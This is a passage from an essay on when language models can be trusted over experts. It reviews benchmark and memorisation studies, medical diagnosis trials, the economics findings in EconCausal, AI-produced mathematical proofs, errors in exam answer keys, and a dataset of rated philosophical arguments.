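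This check can miss a lot, though. For some of the models, the researchers knew exactly which scientific articles were in the training text, and the ratios for those articles largely overlapped with the ratios for articles that were not in it. The measure can therefore detect a text that appeared hundreds of times in training, but not one that probably appeared only once. Luo and colleagues suggest that a model stores a single article as part of a general pattern instead of word for word. Even if so, that pattern could still include which way a result went.

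The second check used publication dates. A paper from January 2023 was more likely than one from October to be in the training text, perhaps as an early draft posted online. If the models were recalling results, they should have done better on the earlier papers, but they didn't.

The strongest check was to train a new model, much as other researchers have done with historical models. In *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, Luo, Sun and Love (2024) trained a model with only 124 million weights on 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022 and nothing else. All the test papers came out later. The model got 63% right, almost exactly the experts' score, and a version with 774 million weights beat the experts.

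Recall of the published results can't explain either score. It could still explain part of the larger models' 81.4%, because the small model scored about 18 points lower and nobody controlled the larger models' training text in the same way. But the larger models also had far more weights and training text, which should help even without recall.

### Models that learned to read backwards

Even if the models weren't recalling the results, another experiment makes it doubtful that they were reasoning from each study's methods to its outcome, as a neuroscientist would. In *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024) reversed the same twenty years of papers so that each one began with its last character. They trained models of three sizes on the reversed text and tested them on reversed abstracts. These models did slightly better than models trained on normal text, though the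 difference could easily be due to chance. The largest backward model also beat the human experts.

A backward model processes the results before the methods, so it never predicts a result from a description of the experiment. It learns which methods tend to come with which results. In principle, this is enough for BrainBench, which measures how well the parts of a passage fit together, because the probability of a whole passage is the same whether one calculates it forward or backward.

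The backward models' difficulty rankings also resembled the neuroscientists' even less than the forward models' did. The correlation was 0.05, compared with 0.13 for forward models of the same sizes.

This success is hard to classify as either recall or argument. The models hadn't been trained on the results, so they weren't repeating anyone's opinion of them. Their choices depended on the background and methods, which is part of what independent inference requires. But they produced no chain of steps that a neuroscientist could inspect, and what they learned may be many weak associations, none of which would convince anyone on its own. Luo and colleagues suspected that prediction in neuroscience depends on many noisy signals spread across the literature, in which case writing out step-by-step reasoning wouldn't help.

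A reader can reasonably trust such a model on new questions of the same type because of its track record. That trust doesn't extend to a question like Newcomb's problem, where nobody can collect a track record and the reader can only judge the argument. BrainBench also tested models from 2023 and earlier without letting them write anything, so its results are limited evidence of how current models work when they reason at length.

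### What an expert can add to a more accurate model

If a model is right in 72% of its disagreements with an expert, the expert is right in the other 28%. In *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested whether the less accurate side can still contribute. They used answers from three versions of Llama 2 and from neuroscientists on a separate set of 100 BrainBench pairs that GPT-4 had written.

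Their method adds up the team members' votes. Each vote is positive for one abstract and negative for the other, and its size depends on how confident the member was. The researchers used past answers to decide how much weight to give each member's votes. Every team of models became more accurate when a human joined it, even though the humans did worse than the models on average. Pairing a model with a human also worked better than pairing it with another model, because the human made different mistakes.

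When the researchers counted only the votes and ignored how confident each member was, adding a human no longer helped reliably. If a model is 60% confident in one abstract and an expert is 85% confident in the other, both figures are accurate, and their errors are unrelated, then the odds that the model's choice is right are 1.5 × (0.15 ÷ 0.85), or about 0.26, which is a probability of 21%. A reader should side with the expert in this case, even though the model has the better overall record.

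Yáñez and colleagues deliberately chose three models that were not the best available. They note that a much stronger model would gain less from a human partner, and one that was never wrong would gain nothing.

### Hard cases from a medical journal

A diagnosis is a prediction that later evidence can check. On 22 October 2026, Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that makes a language model act as a panel of doctors. According to the Korean news report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. General doctors correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and internet searches, and 22% without them. On more typical cases from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80% and the doctors 47%.

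Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) describe the method in an earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*. The doctor or system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests until ready to give a diagnosis. One language model holds the full case file and reveals only what the doctor or system asks for. Another compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as right if it would lead to much the same treatment.

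The model with the case file has access to the diagnosis, and it generates plausible results for any test that the journal's article doesn't mention, so its replies could give the diagnosis away. Doctors reviewed 508 of these replies, found possible problems in eight, and judged that none revealed the diagnosis.

Memorisation is a greater worry, because the journal published these cases between 2017 and 2025. Nori and colleagues set aside the 56 newest, most of which appeared after the models' knowledge cutoffs, and MAI-DxO did about as well on those as on the rest. But researchers need fresh cases for each model, because a case that was new to an older model may be in a newer one's training text. Сизов (2026) reports in *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* that the best results in the *Science* study came from newer models, GPT-5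 and GPT-5.5.

One example in the 2025 version shows that memory alone doesn't decide the answer. A patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitiser. OpenAI's o3, given the case with a simple prompt, settled on a harmful reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan and gave the wrong diagnosis. When the same model ran inside MAI-DxO, one of its roles was to keep a list of possible causes, which included poisoning in the hospital. It asked the patient about hand sanitiser, ordered a test for toxic alcohols and got the diagnosis right. The training text was the same both times, so the better answer came from how the model worked through the case.

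Critics have mostly objected to how the doctors took the test. In 2025, Nori and colleagues compared MAI-DxO with 21 general doctors, who got 20% right. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out that the doctors had no access to colleagues, textbooks or search engines. Nori and colleagues had banned searching because the doctors could have found the published cases online. The newer results suggest these restrictions matter, but not enough to explain the gap. Reference material raised the doctors' score by 14 points, which closed about a quarter of the 61-point gap between 22% and 83%.

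The choice of doctors is a more serious problem. As Сизов notes, specialists or teams of doctors usually handle cases this hard, and neither took part. The journal's published diagnosis normally comes from specialists and laboratories that worked on the case. If a model beats a family doctor by recognising a rare disease, its diagnosis matches that of the specialists in that disease. So the study shows that a model can be right when a generalist is wrong, which is useful to patients, but it contains few cases of a model disagreeing with the people who know most about the question.

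The journal also picks its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and none of its patients is healthy. Nori and colleagues therefore couldn't measure how often their system would diagnose a disease in a healthy person. A system that favours rare diseases would do well on these cases but badly in an ordinary clinic. The emergency cases partly address this objection, because the system still led by 33 points on them. But they were also simulations, and EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes that the study did not establish what would have happened to patients. Microsoft is working with a Boston hospital to test the system on real patients.

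### Records of real emergency patients

In an earlier study, published in *Science* in April 2026, Peter Brodeur and colleagues gave o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the written records of 76 people who had come to the emergency department of a US teaching hospital. At triage, the first assessment on arrival, when doctors know least, the model identified the right diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% and 50% for two senior doctors, according to the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026) reports that the model's 67% included diagnoses that were close to correct.

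Private hospital records are much less likely than journal articles to be in a model's training text. The study also included published cases, so Brodeur and colleagues compared the model's accuracy on cases from before and after its knowledge cutoff and found no significant difference. Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI at the University of Surrey, told the Science Media Centre that this makes contamination unlikely, but that only a study of future patients could rule it out.

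The model's 12-point lead over the better of the two doctors could be chance. With only 76 patients, a gap that size has a standard error of about 8 points if the model's errors and the doctor's are unrelated. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield objected that the researchers hadn't analysed which patients the model got wrong. If its errors were concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms, its average accuracy would be a poor guide for them. Other critics noted that the model worked only from text, while a doctor in an emergency department can examine the patient.

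Xing also pointed to the same study's experiment on managing patients' care. Doctors working alone scored 34%, doctors using GPT-4 scored 41%, and GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing suggested that the doctors may have deferred to the model without realising it. The doctors using GPT-4 did no better than the model alone, whereas in the neuroscience teams, combining human and model answers beat either one. A formula combined the neuroscience answers by weighing each side's confidence against its past record, while the doctors had to decide for themselves when to overrule the model. The tasks were also very different, so the method of combining answers may not be the only reason the results differed.

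A model can also reach the right final diagnosis without being good at the earlier steps. HealthDay's *large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026) reports a study in *JAMA Network Open* by Arya Rao and colleagues, in which models were highly accurate on final diagnoses but worse at listing the possible explanations earlier in a case. A doctor would need that list to judge whether the model had considered the doctor's own diagnosis and had a reason to reject it.

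### More accurate overall, but still wrong in many disagreements

There are many possible diagnoses, so when a model and a doctor disagree, they may both be wrong. The next table repeats the earlier calculation for the medical studies. It again assumes that errors are unrelated, and it treats the model and the doctor as each giving a single diagnosis. The last column also assumes that two wrong diagnoses never match.

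| Test | Model's accuracy | Expert's accuracy | Model right, when exactly one side is right | Model right, in all disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrainBench | 81.4% | 63.4% | 72% | 72% |
| Very hard published cases | 83% | 36% | 90% | 76% |
| Typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 82% | 68% |
| Triage of real patients | 67% | 55% | 62% | 48% |

In the last row, the model is more accurate than the doctor overall. When they disagree, the model is right in 47% of cases, the doctor is right in 29%, and the patient has something neither suggested in the other 24%. The model's diagnosis is therefore the better single guess, but because it is wrong slightly more than half the time, a disagreement of this kind is a better reason to order another test than to switch to the model's diagnosis.

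It is less safe to assume that errors are unrelated in medicine than in BrainBench, since some patients are hard for everyone to diagnose. If the model and the doctors tend to misdiagnose the same patients, the model is right in a larger share of the cases where only one side is right, but in a smaller share of all disagreements.

### Economists and findings that don't carry over

*EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) tests models on economics questions whose obvious answer is sometimes wrong. It uses 10,490 findings from 2,595 studies that leading economics and finance journals later published. Each finding concerns the effect of one thing on another in a particular place and time, such as the effect of a minimum-wage increase on employment. Models had to identify whether the study reported a positive effect, a negative one, no significant effect or a mixture.

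In the second of three tasks, the researchers also gave the models a real finding from a related study done somewhere else. In 124 of the 415 questions, the two studies reached different results, so repeating the finding they were given would lead the models to the wrong answer. The table shows how often 19 models were right on average.

| | No earlier finding | Unrelated finding | Related finding |
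|---|---|---|---|
| The two studies agree | 83.3% | 79.4% | 87.7% |
| The two studies differ | 55.8% | 51.8% | 44.3% |

The related finding improved models' answers when it also held in the new setting and made them worse when it didn't. Models often erred by relying too heavily on what economists had found in one place to predict the result in another, even when the description of the new setting gave reasons to expect a different result. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, mostly avoided this error and answered 80.6% of the conflicting questions correctly.

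Three economists answered ten questions from each task under the same conditions. The researchers compared the economists with the average of the commercial models on those questions.

| Task | Economists | Commercial models |
|---|---|---|
| Related finding given | 70.0% | 68.9% |
| Related finding given, but the two studies differ | 47.2% | 36.3% |
| Related finding given with a false result | 23.3% | 50.3% |

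The economists also scored lower than the models when they had no earlier finding to go on. With so few people and questions, only the gap in the last row is large enough to be worth explaining. In that row, neither the economists nor the models knew that the researchers had falsified the earlier finding. The economists did no better than guessing among the four answers, perhaps because they took the false finding seriously. That would be reasonable for people who expect an experimenter to give them real evidence, so the gap may reflect trust more than knowledge of economics.

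Lee and colleagues also looked for signs of recall. The commercial models could identify the source of about 23% of the findings in the first task, but doing so was not reliably linked to answering correctly. On studies published after the models' cutoffs, the commercial models scored 4.7 points lower and the open ones 1.0 point higher, so there was no consistent drop. A program that only counted words got about 47% right, while the language models averaged 68%, so the wording of the questions doesn't reveal most of the answers.

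The models did poorly when a study had found no significant effect, predicting this correctly only 19% of the time. Journals tend to prefer studies that find an effect, so a model trained on published papers will lean toward predicting one. The same problem could affect BrainBench, where both versions of an abstract usually report a finding and the version counted as correct is the one the journal printed. Some published findings do not hold up when other researchers repeat the experiment. An expert who correctly doubted such a finding would be marked wrong, and a model that had learned what journals publish would get the point.

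## Disagreements settled by proof or by rechecking the experts' answers

A mathematical proof can settle a single disagreement, while a track record only shows which side is usually right. Anyone who accepts the premises and can check the steps has to accept the conclusion, regardless of how the proof was produced. In 2026, language models proved several results that specialists had not expected.

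### The matrix multiplication exponent

A matrix is a grid of numbers. Multiplying two grids that each have *n* rows and *n* columns takes about *n*³ multiplications by the textbook method, because each of the *n*² entries in the answer is a sum of *n* products. In 1969, Volker Strassen found a way to multiply two-by-two matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Larger matrices can be split into four blocks each, and the same method can be used repeatedly to multiply the blocks. Each doubling of *n* then multiplies the number of multiplications by seven instead of eight, so the total is about *n*^2.81.

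The exponent of matrix multiplication, ω, is the lowest power that any method can get arbitrarily close to. It can't be below 2, because the answer has *n*² entries. The table shows what different exponents would mean for matrices with 10,000 rows, ignoring constant factors.

| Exponent | Where it comes from | *n* to that power |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Textbook method | 1 trillion |
| 2.81 | Strassen, 1969 | 170 billion |
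| 2.371 | Best method by 2024 | 3 billion |
| 2.25 | OpenAI's result, 2026 | 1 billion |
| 2 | What many researchers expected | 100 million |

The consensus that ω was 2 was a guess, shared by many people who had all seen the same thin evidence. Upper limits on ω had been falling for decades, and nobody had found a reason they would stop before reaching 2. According to Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, the best lower limits showed only that a method needs some multiple of *n*² multiplications, such as 2.5*n*², and a constant multiple doesn't affect the exponent. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls colleagues expressing "extreme confidence" that ω was 2. Aaronson doubted it, but only because there was no strong argument either way.

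OpenAI's models settled the question in two steps. In October 2026, the company published a method that achieves an exponent of 9/4, or 2.25, over the complex numbers. *Exposition of OpenAI's Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* (Shpilka, 2026) explains the method for other specialists. Several mathematicians soon found their own proofs. One group extended the result to every field, meaning every number system with ordinary addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and showed that this kind of argument could never give an exponent below 9/4, though a different kind still might.

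On 24 November, a 111-page paper by an OpenAI model ruled that out. The proof is by contradiction. If some method beat 9/4 by a fixed margin, it could repeatedly compress a kind of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Enough rounds of compression would take these networks below the minimum size that another theorem in the paper establishes.

Two outside researchers pointed out that the theorem about networks answers a question from the 1970s about circuits made of simple yes-or-no switches. Earlier results had shown only that the circuits for problems of this kind must grow in proportion to the length of the input, and this theorem shows that they must grow faster. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, reports that nobody at OpenAI had noticed the connection. If so, OpenAI's staff can't have steered the model towards the circuit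 result.

### What the computer check covers

Few people can judge a 111-page proof in this area, but OpenAI also wrote the result in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. The formal version describes programs that add, subtract and multiply, and counts each operation as one unit of work. It defines the exponent as the lowest growth rate such programs can approach, and proves that the exponent equals 9/4 over every field.

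A checker can confirm that the steps are valid, but a person has to read the definitions to see whether they match what mathematicians mean by the exponent. Maier read them and found them short and clear. They leave out division, which the written paper allows, but Strassen showed in 1973 that allowing it doesn't change the exponent over infinite fields. The formal version also omits the paper's more precise claim that multiplying two matrices of any size *n* takes at least *n*^(9/4) ÷ 2 multiplications or divisions.

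On 5 December, an outside project rebuilt the Lean proof from scratch and ran it through two separate checking programs. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) reports that both programs accepted the proof and that it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms. The check matters because AI-written proofs can contain mistakes. In October, OpenAI withdrew three papers in another area of mathematics, none of them formalised, after someone found a sign error.

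### Other conjectures that models refuted

The May 2026 disproof of Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture is a clearer case of a model contradicting specialists. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2*n*. Erdős rescaled the grid to get slightly more, and conjectured that no arrangement could beat this by much. Alon, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, write that "perhaps most experts believed the conjecture". Those experts had better evidence than the experts on matrix multiplication, since mathematicians had proved similar statements for most other ways of measuring distance.

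The model found arrangements with at least *n*^(1+δ) pairs for some fixed δ above zero, and the mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, the guaranteed number of partners per point doubles only when the number of points grows by a factor of about 3 × 10²¹, so nobody could have spotted the pattern by drawing examples.

The construction treats points as complex numbers, so two points are one unit apart when their difference has size 1. Erdős's grid uses numbers of the form *a* + *bi*, where *a* and *b* are whole numbers. The model replaced these with a sequence of increasingly complicated number systems that contain many more numbers of size 1. According to OpenAI (2026), the model produced the proof while the company was testing it on a collection of Erdős's problems.

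Two months later, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used Claude Fable 5 to refute the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939. It concerns functions that turn several numbers into the same number of new ones using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant of such a function measures how much it stretches or shrinks space around each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, the function can be reversed, so two different inputs can never give the same output. Alpöge posted this function of *x*, *y* and *z*:

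- First output: (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- Second output: *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- Third output: 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Fortune (2026) explains that the determinant is −2 at every point, yet three different inputs, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), all give (−1/4, 0, 0). Anyone who can multiply fractions can confirm these outputs. For the second input, 1 + *xy* and 4 + 3*xy* both equal −1/2, so the first output is −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, also checked the function with Isabelle, another proof checker.

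It is less clear what specialists had believed about this conjecture. An article reposted by Human Progress says that academics spent decades trying to prove it, but this doesn't show that they believed it, since people also try to prove statements they doubt. In *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, the mathematician Cook (2026) asked Claude what most mathematicians had thought before the counterexample. Claude replied that there was no counterexample and that the problem was still open. Within days of a Claude model helping to refute the conjecture, Claude was still giving the outdated answer from its training text. A chatbot's offhand answer to a question can be a poor guide to what a model can find out by working on it.

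In October, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the exponential time hypothesis, which computer scientists had relied on for nearly thirty years. The hypothesis concerns how long it takes to find a setting of *n* switches that satisfies a list of rules, each of which requires at least one of three switches to be in a given position. Trying every setting takes 2^*n* steps. Researchers knew faster methods, but each added switch still multiplied the work by some fixed factor above 1. The hypothesis was that this factor can't be made arbitrarily close to 1. OpenAI's proof, which Lean has checked, shows that it can. *Exponential Time Hypothesis Disproof by AI Awaits Expert Verdict* (2026) reports that Anthropic also has a disproof.

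许 (2026) reports in *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设* that Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, who proposed the hypothesis, joined the team working through OpenAI's proof. Impagliazzo called the first version completely unreadable. Mathematicians can therefore know that a model was right and they were wrong well before they understand why.

### Old solutions mistaken for new ones

A valid proof doesn't show that the model was the first to find it. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, then a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's unsolved problems. According to Tokenfeed, the model had only found solutions that were already in the literature.

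The mathematician Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, corrected the claim within days. Bloom explained that the site marks a problem as open if Bloom doesn't know of a solution, even though one may exist. Researchers at OpenAI had been using GPT-5 to search for papers, and Weil had misunderstood their results. Weil deleted the post. Finding the old papers was still useful, since some were obscure, but it was evidence that the model could search, not that it could do original mathematics.

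This mistake was easy to catch because the model had pointed to the papers. It would be harder to catch a model that reproduced a proof from its training text without naming the source. People who check AI solutions to Erdős's problems now routinely search for earlier solutions. A public list started by the mathematician Terence Tao separates new solutions from those that had a precedent.

An unsuccessful search for a published solution is more reassuring for some problems than for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of the obscure problems on a list already have a published solution, and that a careful search finds it 80% of the time. If the search finds nothing, the chance that a published solution exists is still about 8%. For a famous conjecture the chance is far lower, because a published refutation would have become well known.

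Alon and colleagues checked the unit distance proof in more detail by tracing its ideas to earlier work. Number theorists already knew how to build the sequence of number systems that the proof needs, and others had used a similar counting argument for a different purpose. The new step was to let the number systems grow more complicated without limit and apply them to this problem. Alon and colleagues also found that the model had made part of the argument harder than necessary by using many prime numbers where one was enough. A copy of a polished proof would be unlikely to include that extra complication.

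Another team tested whether a different model could find the same idea. Their system, described in *Stellar Colosseum* (2026), ran Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro through 15 rounds of exploration, carrying partial results and failed attempts from each round to the next. Without internet access, it arrived at the central approach of OpenAI's proof. Google had released the model before OpenAI announced the disproof, so the model's training data is unlikely to have included it. But the team already knew the conjecture was false when they chose the problem. A mathematician in 1990 would not have had that reason to look for a counterexample.

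### Wrong answers in the experts' key

Exam answer keys are sometimes wrong, though researchers usually treat a model's disagreement with the key as an error. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of about 2,500 very hard questions that academics wrote to test models. In July 2025, FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. An AI agent that searches the scientific literature compared each answer with published research, and human experts reviewed its findings. FutureHouse estimated that 29% of the answers, give or take about 4 percentage points, directly conflicted with peer-reviewed papers.

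One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the answer key gave oganesson. Physicists had made only a few atoms of it, and these lasted about a millisecond. FutureHouse cited predictions that oganesson would be a solid and too reactive to count as noble.

The exam's makers, the Center for AI Safety and the company Scale AI, responded by having experts review questions in biology, chemistry and health. The reviewers disagreed with about 18% of the answers. The two estimates measure slightly different things, and neither is exactly an error rate, because papers and reviewers can be wrong too.

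The way the makers chose questions helps explain this. They accepted a question only if leading models failed to give the answer in the key, and a model that knows the subject will usually fail a question whose key is wrong. Suppose academics submit 1,000 questions, 50 of which have wrong keys, and models answer 80% of the sound ones correctly. The filter keeps 190 sound questions and all 50 faulty ones, so the share with wrong keys rises from 5% to 21%. The makers' reviewers were also unlikely to catch these errors, because their instructions didn't require them to verify an answer fully if that would take more than five minutes.

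The next table shows how often a model would be right when it disagrees with an answer key, if the model's errors were unrelated to the key's and two wrong answers never matched.

| Model's true accuracy | If 18% of the key is wrong | If 29% of the key is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 15% | 22% |
| 70% | 30% | 40% |
| 90% | 62% | 72% |

When models were weak, a mismatch between a model's answer and the answer key nearly always meant that the model was wrong. A mismatch is more likely to mean the key is wrong when a strong model takes a flawed exam. Researchers can tell which answer is wrong only by rechecking. They should use evidence that the model and the question's author didn't share, such as a measurement or a calculation, rather than a second model's opinion.

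### The argument that models can't go beyond their text

Some researchers hold that a model could never be right against the experts except by luck or by copying someone else. A recent version of this view comes from Kimuya, Mwadulo and Kinyua (2026), in *The Novelty Horizon, H_N*. They argue that a model fails at any task that meets one of three conditions:

- It lies outside the convex hull of the training data, which is everything one could produce by averaging training examples.
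- It requires reasoning about causes that the correlations in the training data don't capture.
- It depends on information from after the knowledge cutoff.

Their experiment concerned an electrical circuit with diodes, which limit the voltage. They asked a language model to write a program that would generate realistic measurements of the circuit, giving it first only basic details and then the full experimental procedure. In real measurements, voltage and current departed from the expected relationship by about 0.006 ohms because instruments are noisy, but in the generated data the discrepancy was about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ ohms, which is only rounding error. When the model had the full procedure, its program also put every reading below 0.3 volts, where the diodes' effect doesn't show.

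The second failure is a real mistake about physics, since the procedure named the components. The missing noise is weaker evidence, because a program that calculates one quantity from another isn't measuring anything. A physicist who had never seen the circuit might have added noise, but would have had to guess its pattern. The experiment is a good reason not to accept invented data in place of measurements, but it doesn't test whether a model can draw a new conclusion from premises it already has.

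Mathematics does test that, and the results are strong evidence against the broader claim. No text before October 2026 contained a method with an exponent of 9/4, and none before November contained a proof that no method can do better. A defender could argue that both were inside the convex hull because the models built them from known ideas, but then the hull includes answers that experts had missed for fifty years, and being confined to it wouldn't stop a model from correcting them.

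The first condition also has a technical problem. A new example lies outside the hull if it is more extreme than every training example on even one feature. With 1,000 training examples and 1,000 unrelated features, this happens at least 86% of the time, so being outside the hull is normal and can't by itself explain failure. It is also unclear what averaging two proofs would mean.

The third condition is correct about facts. Claude couldn't know from its training text that someone had refuted the Jacobian conjecture. But finding the counterexample required no new facts, since the function gave the same outputs in 1939 as it does now. A model can be unaware of recent events and still work out something that nobody knew before its training cutoff.

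### Why success in mathematics may not carry over

These results make it much harder to dismiss a model's dissent as repetition without examining it. A model that can find an idea in number theory and use it to solve a problem in geometry might do something similar in law or philosophy, but those fields have no equivalent of a proof checker. Suppose a model writes 100 arguments against accepted views, and five are sound. In mathematics, a proof checker can reject the other 95, so the public hears about only the five discoveries. Readers in law or philosophy would have to judge all 100 themselves, and many would be persuasive.

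Developers can use the same filter in training by rewarding a model when its proof passes the checker. On a disputed philosophical question, they can reward only answers that people or other models find convincing. That training could make the model more persuasive without making it right more often.

Mathematicians distinguish unusually sharply between what they have proved and what they only expect, and in these cases the models overturned only expectations. A consensus on a medical treatment usually rests on trials, so these cases don't show that it is as easily overturned as the belief that ω was 2.

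In Newcomb's problem, a model could prove in Lean which choice has the higher evidential value, but two-boxers already accept that calculation. A proof checker can't settle whether evidential value is the right standard for choosing, because the proof has to start from a definition of a good choice.

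## Judging the arguments where no answer can be checked

People who disagree about the answer to Newcomb's problem may well agree that a particular argument for taking one box is bad. In *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) use this idea to test whether language models can tell good arguments from bad ones on conceptual questions, regardless of which side the models take. They call a question conceptual if nobody has access to the right answer or to an accepted method of finding it, but people can still make progress by arguing.

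### Why arguments may be easier to judge than conclusions

One of their examples is utilitarianism, the view that people should do whatever produces the most good overall. Alice defends it. Bob objects that people's intuitions about cases such as the runaway trolley seem to depend on more than consequences, and that utilitarianism runs into trouble when the amounts of good are infinite. Someone can judge these objections without knowing whether utilitarianism is true. The first is more central to the view but relies on intuition. The second is harder to dispute but hardly matters if Alice has said she is only discussing finite cases.

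Cooper and colleagues have no theoretical proof that arguments are easier to judge. They point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, yet both sides often accept that certain arguments are important, and textbooks mostly teach arguments. This is good evidence that people can agree on which arguments matter, but weaker evidence that they can agree on how far an argument succeeds, which the test also requires.

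If a model disagrees with experts because it found a flaw in their reasoning, it should also be good at recognising flaws in other arguments on the subject. A model that only repeats a minority view can do so without this skill, and may accept any objection to the majority view.

### The dataset and its rubric

The test is called LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation). By August 2026 it contained 560 position texts, 1,461 objections to them and 2,140 expert ratings of those objections. The position texts come from sources such as books, blogs and students' coursework, and cover subjects including ethics, decision theory and AI safety. Models wrote about half of the objections in the 2025 version. Raters don't see who wrote an objection, though they can often guess.

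The raters give each objection seven scores from 0 to 1:

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position would suffer if the claims under attack were false |
| Strength | How far the objection refutes those claims |
| Correctness | How much of what the objection says is true |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning |
| Dead weight | How much of it contributes nothing to the argument |
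| Single issue | Whether it keeps to one point |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered |

Multiplying centrality by strength gives the share of the position that the objection refutes. Suppose a text argues that X and Y each have an independent 50% chance of being true, and that either would make Z true, so Z has a 75% chance. Refuting X completely would lower that to 50%, a fall of one-third, so an attack on X has a centrality of 1/3. If the objection only half refutes X, its strength is 0.5 and the product is 1/6. The chance of Z should then fall by a sixth, to 62.5%. Raters base the overall score on this product, then adjust it for things like insight and errors.

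Under the rubric, appeals to authority add nothing to an objection's strength. If a text defends dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, the objection that most philosophers reject dualism gets a strength of 0. A model that rates objections by how many experts accept their conclusions will therefore get some badly wrong.

### A familiar fallacy in the wrong premise

Many philosophers hold that nobody can derive a claim about what people ought to do from purely factual claims. One text in the dataset purports to do exactly that:

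1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave this objection overall scores of 0, 0 and 0.05. The premise only reports a belief, and the report could be true even if nobody had any moral duties, just as "Aunt Dahlia believes in ghosts" can be true in a world without ghosts. A better objection is that the "ought" is in the second premise. If everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, as that premise states, then people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do, which is a moral claim. The same experts scored this objection between 0.95 and 1.

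Claude Opus 4 (2025) gave the first objection a score of 0.9. Its explanation called the "ought" inside Aunt Dahlia's belief an example of a well-known fallacy. The fallacy is real, so the model may have recognised a familiar mistake without checking whether this premise made it. Cooper and colleagues consider the error fairly typical of models, which often reach a wrong conclusion without much thought. Adding examples to the prompt prevented some of these errors.

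The first objection correctly concludes that the argument fails to derive duties from facts, but its reasoning is bad. A model that accepted the objection would have reached the right verdict for a bad reason, and a test that checked only conclusions would not have detected this.

### When the raters disagree

When two experts' scores differ widely, they discuss the case. An expert who overlooked something, such as another way to read the text, can add a revised score with an explanation, and the dataset keeps the original. To measure how well this works, four to six experts separately rated 52 objections and then discussed them in meetings for seven to eight hours. They were told to change a score only for reasons to do with the argument, not just because others disagreed.

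The next table shows how far each set of ratings was from the experts' final average. The measure runs from 0 to 1 and puts half its weight on the overall score.

| Ratings | Average difference from the final average |
|---|---|
| Experts, before discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Experts, after discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

The experts have an advantage because their own ratings count towards the average. With four raters, leaving out each expert's own rating would raise the figures after discussion by about a third, to at most about 0.09, still well below GPT-5's.

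Most of the large disagreements came from different readings of the texts or different views about how much detail a refutation needs. In one case, raters with opposite opinions about a conclusion ended up largely agreeing on the strength of an objection to it. This is what the proposal predicts, although it is only one case.

Three large disagreements remained. One was over an objection to a text's argument that only interference by others can make people less free, so poverty doesn't. The objection is that it would be odd to call someone unfree to walk if their government removed their legs at birth, but not if they were born without legs. Four experts gave this objection overall scores from 0.35 to 0.78. A rater who doesn't share the intuition has little reason to accept the objection, so in this case judging the argument is hardly easier than judging the conclusion. Many arguments about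 Newcomb's problem also rely on intuitions about invented cases.

### When the main rater disagrees with the models

Emery Cooper, who has rated nearly all the objections, also reviewed the cases where she and the strongest models disagreed most. Such a review can show whether the model or the expert made the mistake.

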